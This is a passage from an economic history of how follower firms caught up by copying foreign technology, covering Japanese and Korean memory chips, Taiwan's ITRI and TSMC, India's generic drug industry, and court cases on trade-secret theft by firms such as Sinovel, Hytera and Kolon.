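Some followers have caught up much faster than China's engine makers did. Samsung, a South Korean company, made its first advanced memory chip from an American design in 1983 and led the world market for such chips by 1992. Companies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan provide the strongest evidence that copying can lead to lasting progress. But they bought most of the technology from willing sellers, and people study them because they succeeded.

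### From imitation to innovation

Linsu Kim, a Korean management scholar, and Alice Amsden, an American economist, described how these followers usually advanced. In the country that leads an industry, companies start with research, try out rival designs and work out mass production last. Followers go through roughly the same stages in reverse. They begin with a mature product, which they license or take apart. They learn to make it cheaply and well, move on to newer products, and take up original research as they approach the frontier. A mature product suits beginners because they know it can be made, so if their version fails, the fault is probably in their own production.

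*From Adoption to Innovation* (Choi and Shim, 2026) uses a growth model and historical records of Korean technology purchases to estimate how much adoption and innovation each contributed to South Korea's productivity growth. Between 1973 and 2023, the share of total factor productivity (TFP) growth that came from adopting foreign technology fell from 31% to 5%, while the share from innovation rose from 2% to 24%. As Korean companies narrowed the gap with foreign ones, adopting foreign technology raised productivity less, and sellers charged more for it. Together, adoption and innovation explain only about a third of TFP growth in either period. Still, this shift is what we would expect if copying helps a country build its own ability to innovate.

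### Steel and memory chips in Japan

Japanese steelmakers overtook American ones after the Second World War by adopting the basic oxygen furnace and continuous casting early, the same processes that Soviet-trained Chinese plants later took up. Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, explains that established steelmakers had already paid for older equipment. Steel technology also changed slowly enough for a newcomer to build a large modern plant without worrying that it would soon be obsolete. The case supports Gerschenkron's idea that latecomers have an advantage, but it is weaker evidence that a follower will invent the next process, since a company can take the lead by being first to use someone else's invention on a large scale.

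Catching up was harder in memory chips because a new generation appeared every three or four years, and every maker had to buy new equipment for it. The main product was DRAM, a chip that holds the data a computer is working on. Each generation stored four times as much as the last, so the 4K chip, with about 4,000 bits, followed the 1K. In the early 1970s Japanese firms were copying and lagging behind. They had almost caught up on the 1K when American firms released the 4K, and almost caught up on the 4K when the 16K appeared.

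In the late 1970s the Japanese firms began developing two generations of DRAM chips at once, the 16K and the 64K. They had a 64K chip in 1979, at nearly the same time as the Americans. They had also concentrated on improving production. In 1980 the American company Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese makers and found six times as many errors in the best American firm's chips as in the worst Japanese firm's. Most American makers, including Intel, then stopped making DRAMs.

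Japanese chipmakers needed money as well as skill. Between 1973 and 1978 they spent 17.8% of their sales on plant and equipment, compared with 12% for American chipmakers. Many of the Japanese firms, including the mainframe makers Fujitsu and Hitachi, also sold other electronics and could use those profits to keep investing when chip prices fell.

### Samsung's memory chips, generation by generation

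Korean chip factories in the early 1980s mostly assembled foreign parts. Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, decided in February 1983 to invest heavily in memory chips. According to S. Ran Kim's *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics* (1997), the company chose DRAMs because the market was large, the chips were simpler to design than microprocessors, and Japan had just shown that a latecomer could win.

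Samsung bought the technology for its 64K chip from the American chipmaker Micron and had a working version that November. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle*, Samsung built the factory in six months, when two to three years was normal. It also set up a Silicon Valley subsidiary that developed products and passed them to Korea for mass production. When too many chips came out faulty, Samsung formed a team of planners, researchers and production workers to check every possible cause.

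| Chip | Samsung develops it | Source of the design | Lag behind the first makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 1983 | Micron | About 4 years |
| 256K | 1984 | Samsung, with Micron's help | About 2 years |
| 1M | 1985 | Samsung | About 1 year |
| 4M | 1988 | Samsung | About 6 months |
| 16M | 1990 | Samsung | None; first to mass-produce it, in 1991 |
| 64M | 1992 | Samsung | None; first to develop it |

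Samsung was about two years behind on the last chip it made with Micron's help, then closed the gap over three generations of chips that it designed itself. It caught up almost entirely by building on its earlier gains.

The exact lags depend on which milestones one compares. ETRI's *Jump to becoming*, an account by the Korean state laboratory that coordinated research on the 4M chip, says American and Japanese firms already had prototypes of it in 1985. By that measure, Samsung was about three years behind, not six months. Samsung's greatest strength was getting from a design to mass production, which it did a year faster than its rivals with the 16M. Shin notes that even in the 2000s Toshiba was quicker to develop new generations of another kind of memory, while Samsung was quicker to mass-produce them. Samsung had reached the frontier, but its lead in production was clearer than its lead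 in research.

Some of Samsung's own design choices reflected this. As circuits shrank, memory makers had to build the part that holds each bit either upwards in layers or down into the silicon. Im says in *How Did Samsung Become the DRAM Champion?* that Japanese firms led by Toshiba dug down, which gave better performance. Samsung built upwards because it was easier to manufacture and to check for defects.

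Samsung was also lucky. The price of a 64K chip fell from about $3 in the middle of 1984, shortly before Samsung began selling them, to $0.30 a year later. By the end of 1986 its chip business had lost about $250 million, which other companies in the Samsung group had to cover. Then a trade agreement between the United States and Japan led Japanese firms to cut production, which caused a shortage of 256K chips in 1987. Samsung recovered five years of investment in one year. Without the shortage it might have run out of money or given up. But Samsung had designed its 1M chip two years earlier, so luck explains how it could afford to continue better than how its engineers learned.

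Hyundai, another Korean conglomerate, entered the business in the same year and had much more trouble. It first chose a different kind of memory that was harder to make. It then bought DRAM designs from Vitelic, a small American company, but these were unsuitable for mass production, and fewer than 30% of its 256K chips worked. Hyundai learned the process mainly by making chips for Texas Instruments from 1986, and by 1988 a higher share of its chips worked than any other Korean maker's. Samsung already had some experience making chips, while Hyundai was new to electronics and less able to judge what it was buying, a mistake that a thief with little experience could also make.

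### Taiwan and the RCA licence

In Taiwan the government took the first step by founding the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973. In March 1976 ITRI signed a licence with the American electronics company RCA. Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) reports that ITRI's advisers insisted that RCA transfer full manufacturing ability instead of handing over a finished factory. Critics, including some Taiwanese officials, thought a government institute should not make and sell chips.

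According to the IT History Society's *Chintay Shih*, 19 young engineers left for RCA that April. In the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011), Robert Tsao, who joined the project, recalls about 30 in total. They spent a year at RCA plants in four American states, where separate groups studied design, manufacturing, quality testing and equipment management.

ITRI's engineers learned an old process from RCA. It made circuit features 7.5 microns wide, when the most advanced chips had features of about 3 microns, but it was good enough for electronic watches. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* says that within six months of the opening of ITRI's demonstration factory in 1977, 70% of the chips it made worked, compared with 50% at RCA's own factories. A high success rate may have been easier to reach at a new plant making a few simple chips, but the engineers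 had clearly learned the process.

ITRI then moved its know-how into companies. In 1980 it gave the factory and key engineers to a new firm, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC). ITRI aimed for 15% of its staff to leave each year, and about 85% of those who left joined Taiwanese firms. By the late 1990s, about 40% of managers at the neighboring science park had worked at ITRI.

By the time Taiwan mastered RCA's process, leading American and Japanese firms had moved on, so Taiwan was still behind the frontier. In 1987 ITRI helped found Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) with the Dutch company Philips, which contributed money and a more advanced process. TSMC's first head, Morris Chang, had spent about 25 years at Texas Instruments. He doubted that Taiwan could compete with chips of its own, so he decided that TSMC would only manufacture chips that other companies had designed.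 According to Asterisk, TSMC is now the only producer of the most advanced chips.

Taiwan therefore copied foreign technology twice before it became a leader, and part of its success came from a new kind of business that it had not learned from RCA or Philips. By the early 1990s the companies no longer needed ITRI to bring them technology. UMC's chairman complained that ITRI's next research programme would give its new firms an unfair advantage, and in 1993 the government ended the institute's guaranteed annual budget.

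### What foreign know-how did for Korean firms

Samsung and TSMC are only two companies, and their success may have depended on unusually good managers. *Industrialization and the Big Push* (Choi and Shim, 2026) covers a larger group, with 1,634 contracts in which 587 Korean firms bought foreign technology between 1970 and 1982. Japanese companies were the sellers in 57% of the contracts and American companies in 21%. The sellers provided blueprints or training in 95% of the contracts. Most contracts were in heavy manufacturing, which included steel, chemicals and machinery as well as electronics.

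Better firms may be more likely to buy technology, so Choi and Shim found firms whose foreign seller had cancelled a signed contract, for instance after going bankrupt. They matched each of these with up to three similar firms in the same region and industry that had signed in the same year and received their technology. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Seven years later, the firms that received the technology had 61% higher sales and 101% higher productivity than the firms whose contracts were cancelled.

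These effects are very large, but they come from only 38 matched cases. In 25 of those, the unlucky firm later bought technology from someone else and dropped out of the comparison, so the seven-year figures come from even fewer cases. The productivity measure uses revenue, so it could rise because a firm charged more. The direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size.

The gains grew for about four years and then levelled off. A contract thus raised the level of a firm's productivity but not its long-run growth rate, much as the catch-up model predicts for a one-time transfer. The wider effects may have lasted longer. When the share of firms with foreign technology in a local industry rose by one percentage point, sales at nearby firms that never bought any rose by 2.7%. Other firms in the area also became more likely to buy technology themselves. Linsu Kim's case studies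 suggest that know-how spread when workers changed jobs and firms learned from their neighbours.

Choi and Shim built these estimates into a model of the whole economy. In the model, Korea's subsidies for foreign technology, which cost about 0.6% of GDP and ended in 1979, permanently increased heavy manufacturing's share of GDP by 27%. A threshold like this could let temporary copying have a lasting effect, though the result depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data.

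### Research, exports and people

These countries increased their own research as they copied, and there is little sign that copying crowded it out as it did in East Germany. Korean R&D spending averaged 0.46% of GDP between 1970 and 1982 but reached about 5% by the early 2020s, one of the highest shares in the world. Taiwan's ITRI had 400 employees in 1973, ten of them with doctorates. By the late 1990s it had 6,000, including 900 with doctorates.

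Not all of the government research money was essential. Between 1986 and 1989 the Korean government paid about half the cost of a $97 million project to develop the 4M chip, which Samsung had already started working on. Samsung refused to share its know-how with the other members, Hyundai and Goldstar. But staff from each company sat on the committee that judged the others' progress, so Hyundai and Goldstar learned from Samsung anyway.

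Export requirements made failure hard to hide. In the 1970s the Korean government gave large companies loans at interest rates below inflation, on condition that they exported almost from the start, an exchange Amsden called a reciprocal subsidy. A protected manufacturer can sell poor products at home and blame its suppliers, but foreign customers can buy elsewhere. In 1984 Goldstar lost a contract with the American chip company LSI Logic because its chips were not good enough. Samsung's 256K chip did pass IBM's quality tests, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Key Figures Behind Korea's D-RAM Success*.

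South Korea's policy was sometimes less farsighted than it looks. *The Korean Semiconductor Industry* (Mushkudiani, 2000) describes how 59 Korean electronics firms tried to stop Samsung's first joint ventures in 1969. The government let Samsung go ahead but required it to export everything the ventures made, which protected its rivals at home. S. Ran Kim found that the government gave the chipmakers little direct help during their worst years, from 1983 to 1986. Its earlier loans mattered more, because they had helped create conglomerates rich enough to survive the losses.

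Engineers moved in both directions between Asia and the United States. Some Taiwanese engineers trained at RCA, and others came home after careers in American companies. Samsung and Hyundai hired in Silicon Valley because they could not find enough qualified engineers in Korea. Former employees later took Samsung and TSMC technology to Chinese firms. A country that steals designs can also send students abroad and recruit emigrants, but this becomes harder once the victim starts to treat the thief's citizens as a security risk.

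### Licensed copying and selected successes

Most of these companies received much more help than a thief would have. The contracts Choi and Shim studied required the foreign seller to make sure that the Korean firm could produce a product of a given quality by a given date, and to send engineers to train its workers. As with the Chinese steel plants, the results are therefore evidence about know-how that came with instruction, not about designs alone.

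Still, Mushkudiani writes that Japanese chipmakers were especially reluctant to transfer modern technology to Korean rivals. Samsung had also learned a lot from reverse engineering consumer electronics before it made memory chips. Its progress after the 256K memory chip came mainly from its own work. A capable thief could in principle build on a stolen design in the same way, if it could buy the equipment and sell the chips.

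The choice of cases is a more serious problem. In a history of companies that reached the frontier, copying will always appear to come before success, even if most copiers fail. Brazil is a useful comparison because it also wanted its own computer industry. It protected domestic makers until 1990, with a near-total ban on computer imports in the late 1980s, and many of their microcomputers were copies of American designs.

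Luzio and Greenstein (1995), in *Measuring the performance of a protected infant industry*, compared the price and performance of Brazilian microcomputers with those sold elsewhere. Brazilian machines improved rapidly, but more slowly than the foreign machines they were protected from. The best ones typically matched machines sold abroad three to five years earlier. Luzio and Greenstein estimated that protection cost buyers nearly 20% of what Brazilians spent on microcomputers. Samsung had started with a similar lag but eliminated it within a decade.

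Beck, in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, credits the policy with attracting Brazilian investors, building local technical ability and limiting the influence of foreign computer companies for more than ten years. By the standards used here, the industry was a lagging copier, though Brazil probably had more capability than it would have had without the policy.

Protection alone can't explain why Brazil did worse, because Japan also protected its chipmakers until they could compete abroad. Choi and Shim find that high tariffs helped Korea at first, by reducing what foreign firms could charge for their technology. A more likely explanation is that Brazilian makers could survive on sales to domestic customers who had no alternative, while Korean chipmakers exported about 90% of their output. But Brazil also had a debt crisis and very high inflation in the 1980s, so this comparison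 alone cannot show that exports explain the gap.

The successful countries had failures too. In 1982 the Taiwanese government made biotechnology a priority on the advice of the same kind of expert group that had guided its chip policy. The National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute* reports that 30 years later it was not at all clear that the modest results had justified the cost. Good institutions and foreign advice did not work equally well in every industry.

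Timing may also have mattered. The lead in memory chips passed from the United States to Japan around 1980 and from Japan to Korea in the 1990s, but Korea still held it in 2015. Shin thinks the strategy Japan and Korea used had become harder to carry out. A follower that tried it today might not repeat their results.

### What the new leaders still had to buy

Korean companies reached the frontier in memory chips while relying on foreign machines to make them. In 1989 Korea imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment and 90% of the raw materials. In 1994, when Samsung led the world in DRAMs, Korea still imported 91% of the equipment, more than half of that from Japan. Japanese chipmakers had depended less on foreign equipment. They cut the imported share from 70–80% in 1976 to about half in 1980, because Japan already had a fairly strong machinery industry.

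Korea's success was also narrow. In 1993 memory made up 85% of Korea's chip production but only about 28% of world chip demand. Korean Cultural Center (2026) says that Korea still has a limited share of the market for processors, sensors and other non-memory chips, which is about three times as large as the memory market.

Buying machines abroad had advantages. A researcher at Hyundai's institute told S. Ran Kim that Korean firms could choose the best equipment from Japan and the United States, while Japanese chipmakers tended to stay with their domestic suppliers. Samsung saved money and engineers by not developing everything at once. For their most advanced chips, Samsung and TSMC still depend on lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, from the Dutch company ASML. Both companies have led their industries despite this dependence because ASML has been willing to sell to them.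 A follower under an embargo would have to build such machines itself or do without them.

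## Industry history: Indian medicines made by reverse engineering

India's drug makers had much less help than Samsung and Taiwan's ITRI, which bought their first advanced chip technology from companies that agreed to teach them. From 1972, Indian law let Indian companies copy foreign medicines without the inventors' consent, and by the late 1980s India exported more medicine than it imported. Indian companies kept getting better at making drugs, but they have discovered very few new ones.

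### The Patents Act of 1970

After independence in 1947, India kept a British colonial law that let companies patent both a drug and every process for making it. *Strong Medicine?* (Arora, Branstetter and colleagues, 2008) reports that foreign companies held 68% of the Indian drug market in 1970. *Multinationals and Monopolies* (Chaudhuri, 2011) cites an American Senate committee that found Indian drug prices among the highest in the world.

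A committee led by the judge Rajagopala Ayyangar had already advised the government to allow patents only on the processes for making medicines, according to IP India, the country's patent office. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, says the committee feared that foreign patent holders would capture the Indian market without manufacturing there. Parliament followed the advice in the Patents Act of 1970, which took effect in 1972.

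Under the Act, an inventor could not patent a medicine, only one process for making it. The patent lasted five to seven years, and anyone else could sell the same medicine if they made it another way. According to Karuna (2023), other companies could use even the patented process three years after the grant by paying a small royalty. This was a form of compulsory licensing, which the United States had applied to German chemical patents half a century earlier.

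The Act did not require foreign companies to explain how they made their drugs. According to EIX's *The Spectacular Rise of the Indian Pharmaceutical Industry*, they responded to it by discouraging their Indian subsidiaries from working with local firms. Indian chemists did have some people to learn from, since the Soviet Union had helped build state drug factories in the 1960s, and the founder of Dr. Reddy's Laboratories had worked for the state company that ran them. But a firm copying a new Western drug was in much the same position as a thief with a sample, except that it could work openly.

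### Another route to the same molecule

The antibiotic cefaclor, sold by the American company Eli Lilly, shows what chemists had to do to copy a drug. Its structure was public. The molecule has a core of two joined rings, with a chlorine atom on one ring and a side chain on the other.

A chemist looking for a new process works backwards from the finished molecule. They list simpler compounds that could react to form it, then compounds that could form those, until they reach chemicals the company can buy. The core of cefaclor, for example, can come from penicillin, and the remaining steps can use different reagents or happen in a different order. The company then checks each route against existing patents and discards any route that infringes.

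Lilly had patented many of the routes to cefaclor. *Five Years into the Product Patent Regime* (Chaudhuri, Park and Gopakumar, 2010) counts 32 protected processes, while the head of the Indian company Ranbaxy said there were more than 70 process patents. Indian law allowed only one process patent per drug, so most of these patents presumably mattered for sales abroad. In 1992 Ranbaxy found a new and better process, and Lilly then formed a joint venture with Ranbaxy to make cefaclor that way.

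A route that works in a flask may still be too expensive for a factory. Suppose a drug takes ten steps and each one turns 80% of the material into the next compound. Only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the material ends up as the drug. If chemists raise each step to 90%, the figure is 35%, so the same starting materials yield more than three times as much medicine. Chemists also have to control heat in large tanks and remove any impurities that the new route creates. Much of this skill comes from repeated production, as it did in Korean chip factories.

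Indian companies learned to make medicines by reverse engineering, without the inventors' instruction, while Chinese steel plants that received machines without training did not learn to develop the next generation. One reason is that India already had many organic chemists, and another is probably that a copied molecule is easy to check. Laboratory tests can show within hours whether a batch contains the right compound, whereas an engine maker may need to run an engine for thousands of hours to learn whether its turbine blades will last.

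### From the home market to world supply

Foreign companies' share of the Indian medicine market fell to 50% by 1980 and kept falling for the next two decades. Indian companies could sell copies within a few years of a drug's launch in the West. By 1988–89 they exported more than 75% of the active ingredients they made and about a quarter of their finished medicines.

The Hatch–Waxman Act, an American law of 1984, gave Indian drug companies a much larger market. It let a company sell a generic, a copy of an existing drug, without repeating the original clinical trials, as long as it showed that the copy acted in the body in the same way. Indian companies were slow to respond, partly because an overvalued rupee and trade restrictions made exporting less attractive until the reforms of the early 1990s. India had 11 factories with American approval in 1995, 44 in 2005 and 119 by 2010.

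In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered the charity Médecins Sans Frontières a three-drug HIV treatment for $350 per patient per year, while the patented versions cost more than $10,000 in rich countries. Most of that gap reflected the patent holders' pricing power rather than Cipla's efficiency. Indian companies also combined the drugs in single pills, which Chaudhuri and colleagues say became the preferred treatment as HIV programmes expanded around the world.

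Some companies improved the drugs they copied. Ranbaxy developed a version of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin that patients could take once a day instead of twice, and in 1999 it licensed it to Bayer, the drug's inventor, for $65 million. This is good evidence of compounding, because a copier made something the leader wanted to buy.

India now provides about 20% of the world's generic medicines and nearly 40% of those the United States needs, according to *Trade Watch*, a report from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute. In 2025 India exported $25.8 billion of medicines, plus $10 billion of active ingredients. The United States, which invented many of these drugs, now depends on India's copies of them. IANS's *India remains critical drug supplier to US as it seeks pharma self-reliance* (2026) describes a report that calls Indian factories a critical pillar of American health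 care, a dependence that makes it harder for President Trump to bring generic production home.

India's share is smaller by value. Its $25.8 billion in exports made up only 2.5% of the world's pharmaceutical imports, because generics are cheap and expensive medicines come mostly from the companies that discovered them.

### After product patents returned

In 1994 India signed TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which required it to allow patents on medicines themselves by 1 January 2005. Arora and colleagues found that research spending at Indian drug companies rose from 0.23% of sales in 1990 to 1.8% in 2000 and 8.5% in 2005. Some of the rise after 2000 came from falling sales at companies that did little research. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the increase came from 37 companies in a sample of 166, while the rest kept spending about 1%.

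Most of this research was about making existing drugs. Chaudhuri and colleagues estimate that the large spenders put less than a quarter of their budgets into new molecules. Arora and colleagues studied 12 companies with both American patents and permission to sell generics in the United States, and found that more than half of the patents covered ingredients in the generics the companies sold. Investors valued research more highly after 2000 but showed no sign of paying extra for patents on new products.

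Indian companies began searching for new molecules before the law changed. Dr. Reddy's started its search in 1993 and licensed three diabetes compounds to the European companies Novo Nordisk and Novartis, which later dropped all three. A German company abandoned a compound from Ranbaxy, and Novartis gave up on one from Torrent, another Indian firm. Chaudhuri suspects that large companies sometimes license a compound to stop it from competing with their own. That may happen, but most experimental drugs fail even without such a motive.

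By 2010 Indian companies had 30 new molecules in clinical trials and no approvals. It was too early to judge the results, since only two of the 30 had reached the third and final phase of testing. NITI Aayog cites a 7% to 45% chance of approval for a drug that enters the first phase, depending on its type. At 7%, 30 candidates would produce about two approved medicines.

A few new drugs from Indian companies reached patients. In 2012 Ranbaxy began selling the malaria drug arterolane in India, and in 2013 Indian regulators approved saroglitazar, Cadila Healthcare's drug for diabetics with abnormal blood fats. Arterolane came out of an international project, so saroglitazar is better evidence that an Indian company could discover a drug and bring it to market. These are small results for an industry that supplies a fifth of the world's generics.

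The gap remained in 2025 and 2026. NITI Aayog says India's role is growing in efficient drug development, "not in breakthrough drug discovery". India makes about 60% of the world's vaccines by volume, but has 0.6% of the export market for vaccines, blood products and related medicines by value. Its share in hormone ingredients fell from 1.8% in 2015 to 0.3% in 2025, as demand soared for new diabetes and obesity drugs such as semaglutide. Business Today's *India's pharma industry shifts to high value drugs, advanced manufacturing* (2026) reports a move towards advanced therapies, but the trade figures do not show much of it yet.

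### Why the skill did not carry over

A company copying a drug already knows which molecule works. To discover a new one, it has to choose a biological target, such as a protein involved in a disease, then find a molecule that acts on it safely. India had plenty of chemists but too few molecular biologists and few organisations that could run clinical trials. An executive at Glenmark, an Indian drug company, said discovery needs "innovative chemistry, which is not the same as reverse engineering". Glenmark preferred not to hire reverse engineers for discovery because they were used to working alone.

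Indian companies tried to narrow the gap by searching for better molecules against targets that others had already found. This is easier than finding new targets, but the clinical trials are still expensive. The 13 Indian companies working on new molecules together spent $454 million on all their research in 2007–08, while the American company Pfizer alone spent $8.1 billion in 2007. After its setbacks, Ranbaxy cut its research budget by about a quarter in one year, and its owners sold control to the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo. Cipla had no programme for new molecules and did better financially.

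Regulation widened the difference in cost between copying a drug and developing a new one. Since 1984, American rules had spared generic makers most clinical trials, which rewarded India's process chemists. A company with a new molecule still had to run all the trials.

Low prices at home probably mattered less. Price controls limited the profits that Indian companies could put into research, but a successful new drug would have earned most of its money in the United States and Europe. Indian inventors could patent drugs there even when they could not at home, so India's new patent law offered them only a small extra reward. The law also remained stricter than many others about what could be patented. In *Novartis AG versus Union of India* (2013), the Supreme Court of India refused Novartis a patent on a form of its cancer drug Glivec.

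The change in the law may have worked mainly by closing off the easier business of selling copies. Arora and colleagues give a model in which a new drug takes some sales from the copy a company already makes. Suppose, using figures that fit their equations, that the copy earns 300 million rupees and the two drugs together earn 400 million. The new drug adds only 100 million, so the company would not spend 140 million developing it. If the law bans the copy, the new drug earns 178 million in competition with the foreign original, and the research becomes worthwhile. But if the research costs 200 million, it would lose money even after the ban, and the company is left with neither drug.

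Copying could therefore crowd out discovery, but crowding out can't explain most of India's experience. The industry had little capacity for research before 1972, and even after 2005 most companies chose generics over new molecules because generics made profitable use of the skills they already had. Arora and colleagues think the generics business helped Indian companies survive the new patent law better than drug makers in countries such as Mexico, which had to adopt strong patents before the generics market had fully opened.

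China's experience suggests that a country can move from copying to discovery if it funds the change. NITI Aayog notes that China also began with ingredients and generics, then used public research money, tax incentives and biotechnology clusters to develop new drugs. China spends more than 2.8% of its GDP on research, compared with 0.6% to 0.7% in India. Those figures cover much more than medicine, but together with the failed candidates they make shortages of money and biological expertise a better explanation for India's difficulty in discovering new drugs than copying alone. India's process chemistry kept improving because each generic paid for improvements that helped with the next one, while its early work on new molecules earned too little to fund similar progress.

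### Ingredients from China

While Indian companies were winning the market for finished generics, they came to rely on China for the chemicals used to make them. A medicine's active ingredient is the substance that treats the patient, and factories make it from simpler chemicals called intermediates and starting materials. India imported $7.4 billion of active ingredients in 2025, and NITI Aayog reports China's share of the five largest groups.

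| Ingredient group | Indian imports in 2025 | Share from China |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen heterocyclic compounds, used in many kinds of drugs | $2.3 billion | 76% |
| Antibiotics | $1.9 billion | 86% |
| Amino compounds | $0.8 billion | 73% |
| Oxygenated carboxylic acids | $0.5 billion | 66% |
| Heterocyclic compounds with oxygen | $0.5 billion | 73% |

Chinese ingredients cost an estimated 35% to 40% less than Indian ones because of larger factories, subsidised utilities and a climate that saves energy in some stages of production. Some Indian plants closed because they could not compete. Foreign content rose from 13% of the value of India's drug exports in 2017 to 26% in 2022.

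This differs from Chinese fighters' dependence on Russian engines, because Indian companies know how to make many of the ingredients they buy. India exports more active ingredients than it imports, and it is both the world's largest importer of antibiotics and the second-largest exporter. It is weakest in products made by fermentation, in which microbes grow in large tanks, according to The Pioneer's *India's pharma supply chain dependent on Chinese imports, says NITI Aayog* (2026). Penicillin is made this way, so a company could have an excellent process for turning it into another antibiotic and still need a Chinese supplier for the penicillin.

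In March 2020 India's government launched a 69.4-billion-rupee subsidy scheme for 41 critical ingredients and the chemicals used to make them. By December 2024 companies had started production at 34 of the 48 selected projects and had invested about 42.5 billion rupees. Some of the products had never been made in India. Yet China's share of India's ingredient imports has fallen only slightly since 2010, and The Wire's *Niti's Warning on Pharma Import Dependence Meets CII's Case for Chinese Technology* reports that Indian industry still wants Chinese technology and capital. New factories can reduce the risk of a sudden cutoff, but unless they cut their costs, they will struggle to stay open without subsidies or buyers willing to pay more.

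## Court records and company results: firms that used stolen trade secrets

Indian law let drug makers copy openly, but firms that steal trade secrets hide what they took. A lawsuit can reveal it, and later sales show how the firm fared. The results vary widely. Hitachi kept selling mainframes after pleading guilty in the 1982 IBM case, while Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker, lost its stock market listing nine years after it stole an American supplier's software.

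How much a case can show depends partly on how it ended. A guilty plea or a verdict that survives appeal establishes that a theft took place. An indictment is only an accusation, and a settlement usually leaves open whether there was a theft.

| Firm and victim | What the firm took, or allegedly took | Legal outcome | Later position | What else the firm had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinovel; AMSC | Software for wind turbines | Proved: jury conviction in 2018 | China's largest turbine maker in 2010; off the stock exchange in 2020 | Home market, state-linked owners, a recruited AMSC engineer |
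| Pangang; DuPont | Process for titanium dioxide, a white pigment | Proved against the sellers in 2014; alleged against Pangang | Still a large state-owned metals group | State capital, former DuPont engineers |
| Hytera; Motorola | Source code and documents for digital radios | Proved: guilty plea in 2025 | Still selling radios in 2026 | An existing radio business, hired Motorola engineers, home market |
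| Kolon; DuPont | Know-how for a very strong fibre | Proved: guilty plea in 2015 | Doubled its capacity to make the fibre by 2023 | Decades of its own research, DuPont veterans as consultants |
| SMIC; TSMC | Chip manufacturing processes | Settled in 2005; jury verdict in 2009, then a second settlement | About 5% of contract chipmaking in 2025 | State capital, hired Taiwanese engineers, home market |
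| CXMT; Samsung | Process for memory chips | Convictions of former Samsung employees, some under appeal; alleged against CXMT | 9% of world DRAM revenue in late 2026 | State capital, hired Korean engineers, home market |

### Theft that replaced a purchase

The American company AMSC supplied the electronics that control turbines made by Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker and AMSC's largest customer. In 2011 Sinovel suddenly began rejecting deliveries. KSJD's *Judge orders Chinese wind turbine maker to pay 59 million* (2018) reports that AMSC then learned that Sinovel's turbines were running a pirated version of AMSC's software. The source code had come from Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. According to WGBH's *It was a company with a lot of promise* (2018), Sinovel argued that AMSC had broken its contract and that nothing proved Karabasevic had taken the code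 without permission, but the jury disagreed.

Sinovel already knew how to build its turbines, and the stolen software let it run them without paying its supplier. The software did not help it design a better turbine, and the company was soon in trouble for other reasons. Chinese demand for turbines fell, regulators found that Sinovel had inflated its 2011 profits, and years of losses followed. In 2020 the Shanghai exchange delisted its shares after they traded below one yuan for 20 days in a row.

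The legal penalty came too late to have caused this decline, and it was small. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group* says the court put AMSC's losses above $550 million. Sinovel paid a fine of $1.5 million and agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, together about a tenth of those losses.

Pangang's gains are harder to judge. DuPont made titanium dioxide with chloride, which is cheaper and gives a better product than the older sulphate method, according to Courthouse News. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two individuals and company found guilty* reports that Walter Liew, a Californian businessman, assembled a team of former DuPont employees and sold the process to Pangang's companies for more than $20 million. The buyers planned a factory in Chongqing that would make 100,000 tons a year. Liew's defense said the information came from public sources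 such as expired patents, but the jury convicted him, and an appeals court upheld the trade-secret convictions.

That trial was about the sellers and did not establish how well the Chongqing factory worked or how much of its performance came from DuPont's process. Lomon Billions, the Chinese company that later became the world's largest titanium dioxide producer, was not accused in the case.

### Firms that were already close

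Hytera made two-way radios before it took Motorola's trade secrets, but it had struggled to develop digital ones. In 2008 it hired three engineers from Motorola's Malaysian office, who brought source code and thousands of confidential documents with them. Within a few years Hytera had digital radios that worked much like Motorola's. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese telecommunications company fined 50 million*, Hytera developed them at a fraction of Motorola's cost and competed with Motorola through 2020.

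Of these cases, this one gives the best evidence that the secret itself made a difference, because Hytera had tried without it and got stuck. But it also gives reason to doubt how much the company learned. Motorola Solutions' *Legal Actions Against Hytera* lists a September 2025 ruling, in a case about Hytera's newer H-Series radios, that the company was still using the stolen secrets. Seventeen years after the engineers arrived, Hytera had not fully replaced what they brought. It may have been unable to, or it may have found rewriting working code too expensive.

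Hytera survived a long legal fight with Motorola. A jury awarded Motorola $765 million in 2020, which judges later reduced. According to NTD's *Chinese Company Targeted Motorola Trade Secrets, Fined $50 Million*, a court held Hytera in contempt three times and at one point fined it $1 million a day until it dropped a lawsuit in China. Shao's *Hytera ordered to pay $50 million in US trade secret case* reports that in March 2026 Hytera said its business was recovering in Europe, Asia-Pacific and Latin America.

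Kolon, a South Korean company, had even more experience of its own. It began research on aramid, a strong fibre that DuPont sells as Kevlar, in about 1979 and was selling its own version by 2005. It also paid former DuPont employees as consultants and got confidential information from them. McGuireWoods' *National Law Journal Names DuPont Trade Secrets Case* ranks the resulting $919.9 million verdict against Kolon as the fourth largest in the United States in 2011. An appeals court threw out the verdict in 2014. A year later Kolon pleaded guilty to conspiracy and agreed to pay $360 million, including $275 million to DuPont. It kept making the fibre, and by 2023 it had doubled its capacity to about 15,000 tonnes a year.

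SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker founded in 2000, hired many engineers from TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC sued in 2003, and SMIC agreed in 2005 to pay $175 million. TSMC then sued again, and in 2009 a California jury found that SMIC had misused TSMC's trade secrets. SMIC settled for another $200 million and a block of its shares, and its founder resigned.

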